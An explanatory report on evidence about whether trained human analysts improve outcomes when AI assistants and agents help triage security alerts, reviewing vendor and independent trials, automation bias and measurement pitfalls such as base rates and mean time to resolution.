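# Human Expertise in AI-Assisted Security Operations: The Evidence on Whether Trained Staff Improve Incident Response

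## How security teams divide work between tools and people

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Detection software sends the team's investigators, called analysts, alerts about activity that may be malicious. Analysts first triage the alerts, deciding which are real, which are urgent and which the team can close. When several alerts seem to belong to one attack, the team handles them together as an incident.

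Software has always done some of this work, and language models have increased its share. AI assistants summarise, explain or advise while a person investigates, whereas AI agents carry out steps of the investigation themselves and may close cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports that 74% of 534 surveyed security and IT leaders had agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May 2026. The survey comes from Strike48, a security startup with a stake in the subject, and the steep rise may partly reflect who answered.

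The number of teams that have bought agents does not show whether trained analysts still improve outcomes, and there is little evidence from live SOCs across the whole field. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies of AI for sorting alerts and places only a small subset in its top tier, which is reserved for evidence from production systems and the field.

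### One suspicious login

In a hypothetical case, an accounts clerk signs in to her work email from Toronto at 09:02, as she does most mornings. At 09:40, someone signs in to the same account from Lisbon with the correct password.

Both sign-ins leave log entries that record the account, time, network address, device and browser. A central log system, called a SIEM (security information and event management), gathers the entries and runs detection rules over them. No person reads the entries at this stage, and the volume would make it impossible. Ndichu and colleagues cite practitioner reports of large companies whose SIEMs take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day.

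Rules and machine learning do the initial filtering. Microsoft documents several detections that could fire here. "Impossible travel" looks for activity from two distant places in less time than the journey takes, which is close to a plain rule. "Atypical travel" also considers the user's history, and it spends the first 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first, learning a new user's habits. It ignores obvious innocent causes, such as a location that colleagues regularly use or a VPN, a private connection that can make someone in Toronto appear to be in Lisbon. "Unfamiliar sign-in properties" compares the device, browser and network with past ones, and stays off for at least the first five days of a new account. Machine learning also rates the risk as low, medium or high, which Microsoft defines as its confidence that an outsider knows the user's credentials. People are mostly involved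 beforehand, when they write rules and decide which risk level should trigger an alert.

Both travel detections run after the fact, so whoever signed in from Lisbon may already be reading the clerk's mail when the alert appears. The alert can come from a rule such as detection.fyi's *Entra ID Protection*, a public copy of one by the security company Elastic. The rule fires on a risky sign-in to Entra ID, Microsoft's login service. Its notes for the analyst suggest checking whether the detection ran in real time, looking up related events, and finding out whether the behaviour is normal for that user. Neither the detections nor these checks need a language model.

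Newer tools can help with triage. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes about 14 months in a university SOC, where two doctoral researchers worked shifts as tier 1 analysts, who review alerts first. For a typical alert, the analyst looked up the outside address in threat databases, searched the logs for the internal machine that had contacted it, then matched that machine to a device and the device to a person. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small fraction of the time making judgements. The researchers therefore built an agent that runs those lookups and drafts the report but cannot change anything in the SOC's systems. The analyst still decided the verdict and closed the ticket. For the Lisbon login, the analyst would still have to know, or ask, whether the clerk is in Portugal.

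Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent goes further by closing alerts it classifies as false alarms. If it classifies an alert as malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. Analysts therefore see the harmless alerts it wrongly classifies as malicious, but they find attacks it wrongly classifies as false alarms only by going back through closed alerts. As of May 2026, the agent covered only three types of identity alert, all in preview, including password spraying (trying common passwords on many accounts) and suspicious inbox rules. Impossible travel was not one of the three, so the Lisbon alert would go to a person unless Microsoft had also linked the login to a spraying attack.

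Suppose the analyst escalates the alert. Half an hour after the login, a new rule in the clerk's mailbox starts moving every message containing the word "invoice" into a folder she never opens. This triggers a second alert, which correlation software links to the first by account and time. An AI assistant can turn the combined logs into a readable timeline. A tier 2 analyst, who handles cases that need a fuller investigation, then works out what the intruder wanted, which other accounts they touched and whether anybody has already paid a fake invoice, some of which can't be learned from the logs.

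Containment means cutting the intruder off, here by suspending the account, and software can do that unaided. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption suspends compromised accounts, and a preview feature isolates a device from the network when the analysis indicates, with high confidence, that an attacker is using it as a foothold. Staff then complete the investigation and can use Microsoft's undo command to release what the software locked. Suspending an account too late gives the thief more time, while suspending one by mistake locks a clerk out on payday. Most teams in the survey that Infosecurity Magazine covered kept some control over this step. In 47% of them people carried out or approved the actions, in 23% agents acted within set boundaries, and 30% allowed agents high or full autonomy.

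Tilbury and Flowerday's 2024 review *Humans and Automation* recommends more automation for well-defined processes and for less severe, well-understood threats, with analysts in charge of ambiguous threats. The advice is sensible but hard to apply to the clerk's case, which looked routine until the mailbox rule appeared.

In the final step, review, the analyst records what the alert turned out to be. For Microsoft's identity alerts, the analyst chooses between true positive (malicious activity), false positive (a false alarm) and benign true positive (real but harmless activity, such as a penetration test, in which authorised specialists attack the organisation to find its weak points). Teams use these labels to tune their detections. Analysts can teach Microsoft's triage agent through their corrections, but only for email alerts, so a person has to adjust the rule after a login case. Ndichu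 and colleagues list blanket suppression rules among the coping habits of overloaded analysts. If an analyst labels the Lisbon login harmless when it was an intruder's, silencing every similar alert would also hide later intruders who log in the same way.

### Speed and correctness

Every measure of correctness starts from four counts. True positives (TP) are attacks that the tool or person flagged, and false negatives (FN) are attacks that they missed. False positives (FP) are harmless items that they flagged, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items that they rightly left alone. From these:

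precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of items judged malicious that really are malicious. Recall, which some studies call sensitivity, is the share of malicious items that the team catches. A SOC can calculate precision from its own closed cases if the labels are right and everyone counts benign true positives the same way. Under the definition here, they count against precision because they are harmless. Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows how many attacks went unseen. Measuring it reliably requires a test in which the experimenters already know which items are attacks.

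The term "false alarm rate" is ambiguous because papers use it for different measures. The false alarm share is the share of alerts shown to an analyst that are false, or one minus precision. The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless activity that sets off an alert. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found papers using "false alarm rate" for each of these, and several using it for the share of attacks missed. The same detector can have a false alarm rate of 1% under one definition and 99% under another.

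Mean time to resolution (MTTR) measures speed as the average time from opening an incident to closing it, but *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the same abbreviation for mean time to triage. In that survey's test against fixed rules, an agent cut simulated mean time to triage from 7.5 to 6.0 minutes and raised recall from 0.75 to 1.0. The test had six synthetic alerts, so the gain in recall comes from one alert.

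MTTR doesn't measure whether cases were closed correctly. If one of ten suspicious logins is by an intruder, a careful team might spend 30 minutes on each harmless login and four hours on the real intrusion, for an MTTR of 51 minutes. A team that closes all ten as harmless after five minutes each would have an MTTR of five minutes and a recall of zero. If the intruder then spends weeks in the mailbox, that time isn't included in the average, because the case already counts as resolved. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) makes this criticism of AI agents, using the breach of the phone-software company 3CX as an example, and says buyers should test an agent's evidence before they let it close alerts.

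Banstola and colleagues estimate that their agent saved its heaviest users 30–50% of the time they spent on each ticket. The estimate relies on analysts' own reports of how long the work took manually, so it is fairly weak evidence, and it concerns speed only.

### Why most alerts are false

Attacks are rare, and rarity has an effect on alerts that most people guess wrongly. Suppose a system records 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are malicious. A detector with 99% recall catches 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless events, which makes 9,999 false alerts. The share of alerts that are real is then

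99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%

Only about one alert in a hundred is an attack, even though the detector correctly classifies 99% of both malicious and harmless events. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the same calculation with a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result without considering how common the condition is. The false alarms create a staffing problem for a SOC. At 12 alerts per analyst per hour, the pace Erbacher uses in his estimate, reviewing the 10,098 alerts would take about 840 analyst-hours.

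Higher recall barely helps. A detector that caught all 100 attacks would lift the real share from 0.98% to 0.99%. What moves the figure is how often harmless events set off an alert:

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real, with 99 attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 91% |

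Axelsson's own security scenario was harder, with 20 malicious records in a million. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be real.

Accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, does not reveal this problem. The detector in the example has an accuracy of 99%, but one that never raised an alert would reach 99.99%, because it would misclassify only the 100 attacks. Erbacher calls accuracy irrelevant in this field because it gives a correctly ignored harmless event the same weight as a caught attack.

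In some SOCs, far fewer than one in a hundred alerts are related to a real attack. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from a large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to one, as well as reports from analysts that their judgement slipped under the workload.

### Trusting the tool too much, or too little

An analyst in that position will welcome a tool that sorts the alerts, and will also get used to seeing them marked harmless. Automation bias is following a tool's output, or its failure to raise an alert, instead of checking the evidence. It shows in a single decision, as when the agent attributes the Lisbon login to a VPN and the analyst closes the case without asking the clerk where she is. Complacency is monitoring a tool less closely because it is usually right. For example, a team might stop sampling the alerts its agent closes because the agent has gone three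 months without a mistake. This drop in attention may go unnoticed until the tool fails.

Deskilling is losing, or never acquiring, the ability to do a task without the tool. For example, a junior analyst might be unable to trace a network address to a device by hand when an agent goes down. Infosecurity Magazine mentions a report by another vendor, Swimlane, in which 24% of SOC analysts felt that the technology had limited their ability to build skills. This figure measures analysts' perceptions rather than their actual skills.

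The opposite error is ignoring a good tool, which researchers call disuse. For example, after a month of false travel alerts, an analyst might dismiss a real one without reading it. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of plant control rooms led him to expect that most operators would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

*Humans and Automation* sets calibrated trust as the goal, meaning that analysts rely on tools that perform well and are wary of inconsistent ones. They can do that only if they know how good each tool is. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, a companion review by the same authors, calls for tools to disclose both their record over time and their confidence in each recommendation. Telling analysts to be suspicious may lead them to reject correct verdicts instead of accepting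 wrong ones, so studies have to count both errors.

### Four comparisons inside one question

"Do trained staff improve incident response?" sounds like a single question. The studies that people offer in answer to it make four different comparisons.

| Who does the work | What the result can show |
|---|---|
| A person with the tool, against a person alone | Whether the tool helps the person |
| A person with the tool, against the tool alone | Whether the person adds anything to the tool |
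| A trained person, against an untrained person using the same tool | Whether training still matters once the tool is there |
| The same person, before and after long reliance on the tool | Whether skill wears away |

A tool can help analysts catch more attacks even if it would catch still more on its own. In a hypothetical test with 100 attacks, analysts alone catch 70, analysts with the tool catch 85, and the tool alone catches 90.

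*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare attack detection with and without analyst review. Without review, the modelled system detects 98.4% of attacks and has a 14.3% probability of a false alarm. With enough analysts to review every alert, the false alarm probability falls to 0.7%, but detection falls to 88.5% because the model assumes that analysts recognise only 90% of real attacks. These figures rest on assumptions rather than field data, and more accurate analysts would miss fewer attacks. A study without a tool-only arm would record only the reduction in false alarms.

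Vendors often compare the tool alone with the person alone. Microsoft (2026) claims that its phishing agent identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than analysts working by themselves. This ratio doesn't measure the agent's precision or how well analysts would do with its help.

Testing whether training helps requires trained and untrained people to work on the same cases with the same tool. Without the untrained group, any gain could come from the tool or from having any person look at the case. In the invented test, novices with the tool might also have caught 85 attacks, in which case the test would have found no benefit from training. Experienced analysts also differ from novices in ways other than training, including who chose to stay in the job, so the cleanest design randomly assigns who gets trained. To justify keeping trained staff on the case at all, a study must also measure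 the tool alone, because trained people can do better than untrained people and still do worse than the tool.

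## Trials that give analysts an AI assistant

The most direct way to learn whether an assistant helps is to give it to some people and not others, then compare their work. Randomised controlled trials assign the assistant by chance, so the two groups should otherwise be similar on average. The companies that sell the assistants ran or supported most of these trials.

### Microsoft's trials with novices and professionals

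*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft white paper, describes two trials of Security Copilot, the company's AI assistant for security teams. The first, in October 2023, tested 149 novices, who were not required to have security expertise and stood in for interns and new hires. The second, in December 2023 and January 2024, tested 147 professionals from a staffing agency that serves Microsoft and other large companies, 110 of whom had at least five years' experience.

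Everyone logged in to Defender XDR, Microsoft's console for investigating attacks, which held the traces of two staged incidents. In one, intruders moved through a company's network by hand and spread ransomware. In the other, they took over a mailbox, created inbox rules and sent fraudulent emails. Half the participants also had Copilot. All participants answered multiple-choice questions about what the attackers' scripts did, what had happened and how to respond, and then wrote a summary of the incident. The questions were worth 15 points in total. For the summary, Microsoft's security experts listed 15 key facts, and a language model counted how many each summary contained.

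| Average score | Novices alone | Novices with Copilot | Professionals alone | Professionals with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script analysis (of 5) | 2.87 | 3.84 | 3.54 | 3.97 |
| Incident facts (of 5) | 2.88 | 3.59 | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| Response (of 5) | 2.70 | 3.87 | 2.95 | 2.97 |
| All questions (of 15) | 7.15 | 9.67 | 9.07 | 9.74 |
| Key facts in the summary (of 15) | 5.89 | 10.61 | 4.67 | 6.95 |

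The task scores do not add up to the totals. Edelman and colleagues dropped anyone who scored worse than random guessing, and the scores would not add up if they applied that rule to each task separately.

Copilot raised the novices' total by 35% and the professionals' by 7%, and both gains are statistically significant. The professionals improved almost entirely in script analysis, which means working out what a piece of attack code does. Copilot made practically no difference to their results on the facts of the incident and the choice of response.

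Edelman and colleagues attribute the professionals' smaller gain to their training and higher starting point, which left less room to improve. But limited room can't be the whole explanation. Professionals without Copilot missed 5.9 of the 15 points, and the tool recovered about 11% of that shortfall. Novices without it missed 7.9 points, and it recovered about 32%. It seems more likely that much of Copilot's help duplicated what professionals could already work out.

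Without Copilot, professionals scored 1.9 points higher than novices. With it, both groups scored about 9.7 points, and the professionals' lead was less than 0.1. The two trials can't establish that years of experience hardly matter once a newcomer has an assistant, because Microsoft ran them separately and randomised only within each group. The professionals also worked without any of their usual tools, which probably held them back. Unaided novices put more key facts into their summaries than unaided professionals did, so the summary score may reflect how much people wrote as well as how much they understood.

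Participants could also paste Copilot's own text into their summaries, and Microsoft did not ask the grading model to look for unsupported claims. A summary could therefore gain points for the facts it contained without losing any for invented details. Invented details may do more harm than missing ones in an incident report that a colleague will act on.

### How Microsoft measured speed

People who give up finish early, so raw times can mislead. Many novices without Copilot guessed or left questions blank. Edelman and colleagues therefore estimated how long the control group, the people without Copilot, would have needed to match the accuracy of the people with it. They fitted a straight line to the control group's results:

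time = α + β × accuracy

Here α and β are the values that best fit the data. Putting the Copilot group's average accuracy into the formula gives the time the control group would have needed to reach that accuracy. The saving is that time minus the Copilot group's actual average time.

On this measure, Copilot cut novices' time by 25.9% and professionals' by 23.1%. Professionals saved the most time on the incident summary (46.2%) but took 26.3% longer on the response questions. Edelman and colleagues suggest that loading time caused the slowdown, because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open and the response task was by far the shortest. Microsoft calls the professionals' results "astounding" in a marketing sheet, *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot*, which lists the three faster tasks but not the slower one.

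Novices with Copilot estimated that it saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group took only five minutes longer. Some may have been estimating how long equally good work would have taken without it. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about time savings that analysts estimate themselves, including those in the university SOC.

Two Microsoft documents also differ on the size of the novices' gain. *Selected Copilot Experiments* (Edelman, 2024), a set of slides from May 2024, reports gains of 44% in accuracy and 151% in summary content, while the white paper reports 35% and 80%. The white paper mentions changes to the data cleaning and the grading questions since a November 2023 draft, which may account for the difference. The gain is large in both documents, but choices made after the experiment evidently changed its measured size considerably.

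The most important limitation, which Edelman and colleagues acknowledge, is that the four tasks corresponded closely to Copilot's functions, which include analysing scripts, reporting on incidents, suggesting responses and writing summaries. They expect a smaller benefit in real work, where an analyst must first decide which script or login deserves attention, a skill they call "figuring out what needs figuring out". They cite the novices' gain on the incident-facts questions, which cut across several functions, as some evidence that Copilot helps with this too, but the professionals showed no gain on those questions.

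### IT administrators

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) describes another Microsoft trial, which tested 181 freelancers on failed sign-ins, device policies and device faults. Those with Copilot were 34.53% more accurate and took 29.79% less time. Over half of the accuracy gain came from written answers, which required participants to combine information from several sources. On multiple-choice questions, the accuracy gain was not statistically significant, and Copilot users took about 25% longer.

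The method for measuring speed also worked poorly on those questions because it relies on the assumption that extra time improves accuracy. In the control group, people who knew an answer gave it quickly, while others spent time searching the web with little success. Those who took longer therefore tended to score lower, and adjusting for accuracy could not offset the time Copilot users spent waiting for the tool.

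The control group was more realistic than in the earlier trials because its participants could use any other tools they wanted. A quarter of them used another AI, mostly ChatGPT, so the trial measures what Copilot adds to the help people can already find.

### The Cloud Security Alliance study

*Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study by the non-profit industry body the Cloud Security Alliance, covers more realistic work, in which people with SOC or incident response experience carried out whole investigations. In July and August 2025, the alliance randomly assigned 148 participants to work manually or with an AI agent from the security company Dropzone AI (Cloud Security Alliance press release, 2025). The agent investigates alerts on its own, but in this study it supported a person. The manual group used Amazon's threat detector GuardDuty and Microsoft's log system Sentinel, according to Virtualization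 Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025).

Each participant investigated two alerts. One concerned access to files in Amazon's cloud storage, and the other concerned a run of failed logins that suggested credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other sites. A first reviewer would already have escalated both cases for closer study. A participant's conclusion counted as correct if it rightly identified whether the case needed further action.

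The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), an article on the results, reports that 97% of the Dropzone group reached the correct conclusion on the storage alert, compared with 68% of the manual group. On the failed logins, 85% of the Dropzone group and 63% of the manual group did so. The Dropzone group was 45% faster on the storage alert and 61% faster on the logins.

The alliance advertises these results as "22–29%" higher accuracy. Those figures are percentage-point gains, calculated by subtracting one percentage from the other. Microsoft's 7% and 35% are relative gains, which divide the improvement by the control group's score. The two can't be compared directly, so the table gives both kinds.

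| Trial | Without the tool | With the tool | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues, novices | 7.15 of 15 | 9.67 of 15 | 17 | 35% |
| Edelman and colleagues, professionals | 9.07 of 15 | 9.74 of 15 | 4 | 7% |
| Bono and Xu, IT administrators | 5.18 of 11 | 6.97 of 11 | 16 | 35% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, storage alert | 68% correct | 97% correct | 29 | 43% |
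| Cloud Security Alliance, failed logins | 63% correct | 85% correct | 22 | 35% |

Dropzone AI tells customers that analysts with its tool were "22–29% more likely" to reach the correct conclusion, but on the alliance's figures they were 35–43% more likely. The table does not rank the products because a score on multiple-choice questions and a single verdict on an alert measure different things.

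The published accounts of the study also disagree. The press release reverses the article's figures, giving the 22% gain for the first scenario and the 29% gain for the second. Virtualization Review reports 86% and 81% for the manual group, which would reduce the advantage to 11 and 4 percentage points. The article's figures are more credible because they come from the alliance itself and match its advertised range, but the discrepancy is too large to ignore.

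The alliance also scored each investigation against seven steps that experts considered essential, with no partial credit. Between the storage alert and the failed logins, completeness fell by 29% in the manual group and by 16% in the Dropzone group. The alliance attributes the drop to fatigue and concludes that the tool protects against it. However, two investigations are much less work than a normal shift, and the cases differed. People may have completed fewer steps on the failed logins because that case was harder or because they had lost interest in the exercise.

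### Whether the assistant was ever wrong

A participant who copied every answer from the assistant would do very well in these trials as long as the assistant was right. A trial can show whether people catch the assistant's errors only if it includes cases the assistant gets wrong and records its advice on each case.

Neither Edelman and colleagues nor Bono and Xu report how often Copilot gave a wrong answer, or describe planting any errors. Even the professionals with Copilot lost a third of the available points, but they may have believed bad advice, ignored good advice, or never asked for any. The Cloud Security Alliance's article and press release likewise give the participants' conclusions but not Dropzone's, so the 15% of its users who misjudged the failed logins could have been following the tool or overruling it. These trials are therefore good evidence that assistance can raise average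 scores, but they don't show whether trained people notice when the assistant is wrong.

Confidence ratings from the Dropzone study don't show whether the tool created false assurance. Both groups averaged 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, which Virtualization Review takes as a sign that it did not. But a group average could hide participants who were equally confident when the tool was right and when it was wrong. A test for false assurance would have to compare confidence in those two cases.

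*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, does record the assistant's errors. In the study, 34 people tried to spot phishing emails, and 24 people with a computer science background tried to spot intrusions in network traffic. None were professional analysts. Each person judged some examples alone and others with a chatbot. The chatbot's replies were wrong 9% of the time on emails and 13% on traffic, and it often gave no definite answer.

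Participants did better with the chatbot on both tasks. In the network traffic task, their recall rose from 0.59 to 0.75 and their precision from 0.73 to 0.78. Across the two tasks, participants corrected a wrong answer on the chatbot's advice 28 times. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice more often (14 times) than they gave up a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one (eight times). In the email task, they were more likely to follow advice that sounded definite.

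However, each person judged only three emails, or two samples of traffic, under each condition. In the traffic task everyone worked alone first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. None of the participants investigates attacks for a living, so the study doesn't show whether experienced analysts would have resisted the bad advice.

How a tool presents its advice also affects accuracy. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sort 16 simulated alerts each. They were right 65% of the time when the tool showed only its confidence, 71% when it gave short written reasons, 78% when it explained what would have changed its recommendation, and 82% when it showed its confidence and offered reasons on request. The third version took the longest, and novices sometimes accepted the written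 reasons uncritically. No group worked unaided, so the study can't show whether any version was better than having no assistant. Rajhans works for the security company Palo Alto Networks.

### Who ran the trials

Random assignment prevents a sponsor from giving its tool to the best people, but the sponsor can still choose the tasks, the control group's equipment, the scoring method and the figures it advertises. In the Copilot trials, Microsoft chose tasks that suited the product and took away the professionals' usual tools, and both decisions probably favoured Copilot. Microsoft staff also ran the trial with IT administrators and a later one on sorting phishing reports (Bono, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*).

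The white paper reports more of the unfavourable results than the marketing sheet does. It includes the slower response task, the questions on which professionals gained nothing and the novices' overestimate of the time they had saved, all of which a company interested only in promotion would have had little reason to publish. Ndichu and colleagues nevertheless class the work as a vendor's evaluation of its own product, without blinding, peer review or independent replication. The lack of replication is more serious than the lack of blinding, which was impossible for participants because they could see whether they had an assistant. Their review also misattributes some of the results, as its table credits the novices with the professionals' 7% accuracy gain and 46.2% time saving.

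The Dropzone study was less closely tied to the vendor. Cloud Security Alliance analysts examined the data, and the alliance says that Dropzone AI, a corporate member that supported the project, did not influence the content. Dropzone AI calls the study "independent", but its download page for the report, *Beyond the Hype*, says that the alliance "partnered with" the company. This support makes it more valuable for a team with nothing to sell to repeat the study, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

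A recent trial without a vendor sponsor gave a very different result. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND wanted to know how much AI helps less skilled attackers. A follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), reports that the benefit was not statistically significant and that people almost never solved the harder challenges even with AI. The result doesn't contradict Microsoft's, because attacking a system is a different job from investigating an alert, but it does show that access to a capable model doesn't always produce a measurable gain on hard tasks.

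Sperisen and colleagues add that AI from April 2026 made hacking skills much more widely accessible than the language models of 2025 had. Microsoft tested Security Copilot in 2023, when it ran on GPT-4, an even older model. The 7% and 35% gains from that test are therefore poor predictors of how much a current assistant would help an analyst.

Results from a large hacking competition are consistent with Microsoft's finding that less skilled people gain more from AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight with 958 that did not. The AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so some of the advantage may reflect which teams chose to use it.

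### Short sessions and staged attacks

Bono and Xu told their participants to expect about two hours of work, and the Cloud Security Alliance gave each of its participants only two alerts. Many participants were using the tool for the first time, which may have slowed them down. In Bono and Xu's trial, Copilot users spent far longer than the control group on the first multiple-choice question, but the difference was not statistically significant on the rest. Longer trials might therefore show bigger time savings. They might also show more complacency, which has little time to develop in a short trial.

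The experiments used attacks prepared in advance, so no intruder reacted to what participants did. A real intruder might steal more files while the analyst waits for a summary, or switch to another account after the analyst blocks the first. Mistakes also had very minor consequences for the participants, unlike wrongly suspending an account in a real SOC.

The trials also left out most of the harmless alerts that take up much of an analyst's day. Both of Microsoft's scenarios were attacks, and participants knew they were investigating an incident. The Cloud Security Alliance used only alerts that had already passed a first review. An assistant that explains a known attack very well could still give poor advice about which alerts to investigate, and none of these trials would have revealed that.

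## What analysts do when the tool is wrong

In the phishing triage trial that Microsoft published in October 2025, Bono planted wrong answers from the tool to see whether analysts would catch them. The tool, Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. The participants were 167 professional security analysts from outside the company.

### A trial with planted mistakes

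Bono drew 93 emails at random from those that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono created mistakes for analysts to catch. Ten were false negatives, in which Bono changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached a justification taken from a similar harmless one. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message received the explanation for a genuine one. The other five were false positives, which were harmless emails marked as malicious.

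Each analyst sorted 25 emails. The agent's verdict was correct on 23 (four malicious and 19 harmless), and the other two were a planted false negative and a planted false positive. The agent's precision and recall were therefore both 80%, which according to Bono is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples.

Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no sign of the agent.
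- The aware group (56 analysts) saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for every email, and the five emails marked malicious came first. Bono told these analysts that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct.
- The blind group (59 analysts) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but did not know that an agent had arranged them.

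Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. Those with the best combination of accuracy and speed received $85, and anyone who made an honest effort received at least $35.

The table shows how often analysts gave the same answer as the agent. The control group never saw the agent's answers, so its figures show how often people would have given the same answer anyway.

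| Agent's verdict | Aware group agreed | Control group agreed | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% | 6 |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% | 6 |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% | 21 |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% | 29 |

The most worrying result is in the last row. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails that it had marked harmless, while the control group missed 17%. Both differences for harmless verdicts are statistically significant, and neither difference for malicious verdicts is.

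### Whether analysts rubber-stamp the verdicts

Bono concludes that analysts do not "rubber stamp" the agent's verdicts, or approve them without checking. This is plausible for malicious verdicts, because the aware group rejected almost half of the wrong ones and spent 53% more time than the control group on malicious emails. But each analyst saw only one harmless email marked malicious, so the 54% and 48% amount to about 30 of 56 people and 25 of 52. With groups of that size, a wrong malicious verdict could plausibly have lowered acceptance by as much as 13 percentage points or raised it by as much as 25. Bono found no sign of rubber-stamping, but the trial was too small to rule out a fair amount of it.

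The claim that analysts used the agent's verdict as a starting point for their own checks does not hold for verdicts of "harmless". If it did, the verdict should have increased agreement with the agent more when the agent was right than when it was wrong. Instead, agreement rose by 21 points when the agent was right and by 29 points when it was wrong.

Deferring to the agent was reasonable, given what these analysts knew. They had heard that 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct. Without other evidence, answering "malicious" to one of those emails would have earned an average of 0.2 points (5% of four), while answering "harmless" would have earned 0.95 (95% of one). Among the 20 emails that the agent marked harmless, the aware group correctly cleared about four more harmless ones than the control group and missed 0.3 more malicious ones. Under the trial's scoring, they gained about four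 points and lost just over one. But four points may be far too small a penalty for a missed attack in a company where one stolen password can open the whole network.

The planted errors may also exaggerate the harm. The agent had recognised these emails as malicious before Bono changed its verdicts, so they were presumably among the easier ones. The attacks that an agent misses on its own probably look harmless to people too, so analysts working alone might catch fewer of them than the control group's 83%.

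The order of the emails is another possible cause. After the first five, the aware group worked through 20 emails of which only one was malicious, and the long run of harmless mail could have made them less attentive. The blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its results could separate the two causes, but Bono breaks down errors this way only for the aware and control groups.

Analysts with less than a year in the job had recall 8–9 percentage points higher than the others, which is evidence against the idea that experience protects analysts from mistakes. Bono suggests that junior analysts spend more of their working day on reported phishing emails, so the difference may come from recent practice. The study could not randomly assign years of experience, so something else may explain the difference. Bono also does not report whether the newcomers were better at rejecting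 the agent's wrong verdicts.

### Closing every email marked harmless

Bono concludes that if analysts mostly agree when the agent calls an email harmless, the agent might as well close those emails itself and leave people to review only the ones marked malicious. Microsoft's product already worked this way when Bono wrote.

Analysts did not have to look at the emails marked harmless, which also accounts for 83% of the advertised 6.5-fold improvement in malicious emails confirmed per minute of analyst time. The improvement falls to 3.1-fold if a fifth of the emails are malicious and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%.

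If the agent made the same pattern of errors, analysts working this way would catch 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for the control group. Adjusting for experience narrows the gap to four points, which is not statistically significant. Bono infers that analysts saved time without losing any protection. But a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss of several points, and Bono's example of an acceptable difference, in the research question, was three points either way.

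If employees report 1,000 emails, of which 120 are malicious, an agent with the trial's precision and recall of 80% would mark 120 emails as malicious and be right about 96 of them. The other 24 malicious emails would be among the 880 it marked harmless, and closing those 880 would mean missing them.

| What the team does with the 880 emails | Malicious emails caught, of 24 | False alarms | Reviewing time |
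|---|---|---|---|
| Closes them all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviews them with the agent's verdicts shown | 13 | 120 | 26 hours |
| Reviews them with the verdicts hidden | 20 | 300 | 35 hours |

The hours depend on how one reads Bono's table of times, which has a mistake in its units. It labels all the times as seconds per email and gives the aware group 2.8 for malicious emails, 1.8 for harmless ones and 50.5 for the "full corpus". Nobody can open and judge a folder of attachments and screenshots in two seconds, and emails that took 1.8 and 2.8 can't average 50.5 in the same units. In the text, Bono treats the last figure as overall time, and it makes sense as the minutes needed for a whole queue, because five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 minutes take 50 minutes. Misreading 50.5 as seconds per email would give an estimate of only 12 hours for the review.

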